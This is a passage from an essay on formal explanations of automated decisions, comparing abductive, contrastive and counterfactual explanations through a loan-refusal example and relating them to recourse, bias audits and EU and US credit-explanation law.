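The sentences in the experiments resemble formal explanations but don't meet their definitions. "Because she drank few units" is not an AXp, since Zoe's weight and the time she spent drinking could still have put her over the limit. "If she had drunk more" is not a counterfactual explanation in the strict sense, since it doesn't give a new value. The rules used by van der Waa and colleagues come closer because they state thresholds, but they describe the boundary between two pieces of advice, and their definition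 doesn't require the named factor to be enough by itself. Trapp and colleagues come closest on the counterfactual side because their program searches for a smallest change. It then ranks the candidates partly by how recent and unusual the altered events were.

Researchers who work on formal explanations often reason from the mathematics when they discuss what people want. Amgoud and Cooper conclude that explanations listing present values whose loss would change the decision "seem more compatible with human preferences" than explanations listing new values, because the former are more compact and usually fewer. They may be right, but they did not ask any people. In *Impact of Weight Functions on Preferred Abductive Explanations for Decision Trees*, Bounia, Goliot and Chafik rank AXps by "user preference", but they had no real users' preferences, so they used importance scores from other explanation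 methods.

People may not always welcome short explanations. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* suggests that people may find a counterfactual too shallow if it changes just one factor. No experiment described here tests whether people understand the guarantee that makes an AXp different from an ordinary "because". A researcher could test this by telling people that Ana was refused because she had no guarantor and no steady job, and then asking them what the bank would decide about a stranger who also lacks both.

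### Changing a future result

Without such tests, the best guide is what each explanation logically supports. In *Adequate and fair explanations*, adequacy depends on the person asking, who has a particular puzzle to resolve, a limited capacity to follow a long answer, and an interest in being treated fairly.

Someone who wants a different result next time needs to know of a change that would work. An AXp can mislead them, as an example from Bounia and colleagues shows. A decision tree refuses a loan to a client who has no permanent contract, is over 50, earns less than 35,000 a year and has not repaid an earlier loan. The refusal has three AXps, each containing the unpaid loan and two of the other three facts. The banker would rather not mention age, since the client cannot change it, so the program selects the AXp with the contract, the income and the unpaid loan.

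By the hitting-set theorem, the client has four CXps: the unpaid loan alone, and each pair of the other three facts. Repaying the loan would therefore reverse the decision, but a higher income alone would not. If the client earned more and applied again, the bank would still refuse, although being younger would then be enough to reverse the decision. The banker chose this explanation because the client could act on everything in it, but it doesn't show which action would work.

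Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that counterfactual advice assumes that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do, that the change affects nothing else in the person's life, and that the model stays the same. If the bank retrains its model while Ana looks for a guarantor, she may be rejected even with one, although "with a guarantor you would have been approved" is still true of her old application. A bank could promise to honour its advice for a fixed period.

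An explanation can also name a possible change that doesn't help the user. In an example from Trapp and colleagues, a resident wants a dark living room, but the lamp is on because it is after 5 p.m. The program rules out changing the time or the weather and returns the explanation that the lamp would have been off if the room had been empty, which doesn't help someone who wants to stay in the room. "The lamp is on because of the 5 p.m. rule" would be more useful, since the resident could then edit the rule.

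### Contesting a decision

A person can contest a decision by showing that the facts were wrong. Suppose the bank mistakenly recorded that Ana has no steady job. Correcting this removes the reason "no guarantor and no steady job", but the bank would still refuse her because she has no guarantor and no good income. A correction succeeds only if it changes at least one fact in every AXp, so it must include every fact in some CXp. Ana should ask for her CXps or for all of her AXps before gathering documents.

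Ana might instead suspect that the bank did not apply its own rule. An AXp is better for checking this, because it commits the bank to a claim about every applicant. If the AXp says that anyone without a guarantor or a steady job is refused, a single approved applicant who has neither disproves it. "With a guarantor you would have been approved" is a claim about Ana only, so other people's files cannot refute it. Ana can't normally see those files, but a court or regulator can.

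Contrastive explanations may help people assign blame. Winikoff reports a study by Omeiza and colleagues that tested explanations of self-driving cars. People who received contrastive explanations were significantly better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss, though the explanations did not significantly improve understanding.

### Checking for bias

A true counterfactual can hide discrimination. The bank could tell Alice, the employed woman who rents her home, that she would have got the loan if she owned property, without telling her that she would also have got it if she were a man. *Adequate and fair explanations* therefore requires more of an explanation than truth, and considers the case where the explainer is uncooperative. Barocas and colleagues make a related point about power, since counterfactuals and lists of main reasons both highlight some features and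 withhold others, and the decision-maker usually chooses which.

If an AXp contains no protected feature, such as sex or age, the decision would have been the same whatever values those features had. Alice has no such AXp, because changing her sex alone would reverse the decision. An auditor can also test for this kind of bias directly, by fixing all the unprotected features and using a solver to check whether the decision can still change.

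Passing this test clears only one decision. The client over 50 passes the test because the contract, income and unpaid loan guarantee a refusal at any age, but the same client with a higher income fails it. An auditor therefore needs to test many applicants, including hypothetical ones. The test also misses indirect discrimination, such as when a postcode stands in for ethnicity.

*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) notes that popular counterfactual tools focus on how individuals can obtain a different outcome, not on fairness audits. Its method instead matches people from different demographic groups who have similar merits and checks whether the explanations for their outcomes are consistent. This avoids the difficulty of building an accurate causal model, but someone has to decide which features count as merits.

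### Diagnosing a fault

When a car won't start, the driver usually wants to know a fact that nobody has recorded. Finding it calls for classical abduction, since an AXp contains only known inputs. A counterfactual about known inputs doesn't help much more. Celar and Byrne describe research by David Mandel and Darrin Lehman on how people think about a car crash. People tend to name the drunk driver as the cause, but when asked how things could have gone differently, they tend to name background conditions, such as the victim's route home. Taking another route would have prevented that crash, but knowing this doesn't help an investigator find out what went wrong.

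If the fault lies in a classifier, AXps become useful again, because they can show an engineer that the classifier relies on something it should ignore, such as the edge pixels in the handwritten digits. Celar and Byrne's experiments with the reversed app suggest that this helps only readers who know enough to recognise a bad reason.

### What the law requires

Legislators and courts have had to choose between these forms of explanation with little help from experiments. The rules below are as they stood in 2025 and may have changed since.

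The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because she failed an automated credit check. The Court held that she could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see.

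The Court added that it could be enough to tell a person to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and is probably the clearest support a high court has given this form of explanation. But the Court did not rule out other ways to comply. An AXp states part of the rule that the software applied, so it seems to fit the phrase "procedure and principles" at least as well. For Ana, the safest answer would combine her two CXps with a sentence explaining that she needs either a guarantor or both a good income and a steady job.

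Article 86 of the EU's AI Act separately gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the article was to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

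"Main elements" doesn't correspond to any of the formal definitions. The phrase could mean the features in an AXp, those in a CXp, or those with the greatest weight. Explaining the system's role, which is also required, takes more than any of these, because a loan officer may have overruled or ignored the software, and neither an AXp nor a CXp of the classifier's decision can show what the officer did.

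The United States took a third course long before modern machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they may ask for them. Saying that an applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. According to the official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against them. For example, the lender may give "length of residence" as a reason instead of "too short a period of residence".

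A principal reason therefore need not be enough to guarantee the refusal, and removing it need not change the decision. The commentary describes two ways to select reasons in a scoring system. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below either the average for people who only just qualified or the average for all applicants. Both methods compare the applicant with other people, so each contains a foil, which the notice need not mention. The two methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

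The suggested limit of four would also exclude many AXps, since those for the German credit data averaged more than seven features. If a lender cut such an AXp to four features, those four would no longer guarantee the decision.

Ana's notice could list her lack of a guarantor, her income and her employment as the principal reasons for refusing her application, and all three did count against her. But she could not tell from the list that a guarantor alone would have been enough for approval, or that a better income would not have changed the decision without a steady job.
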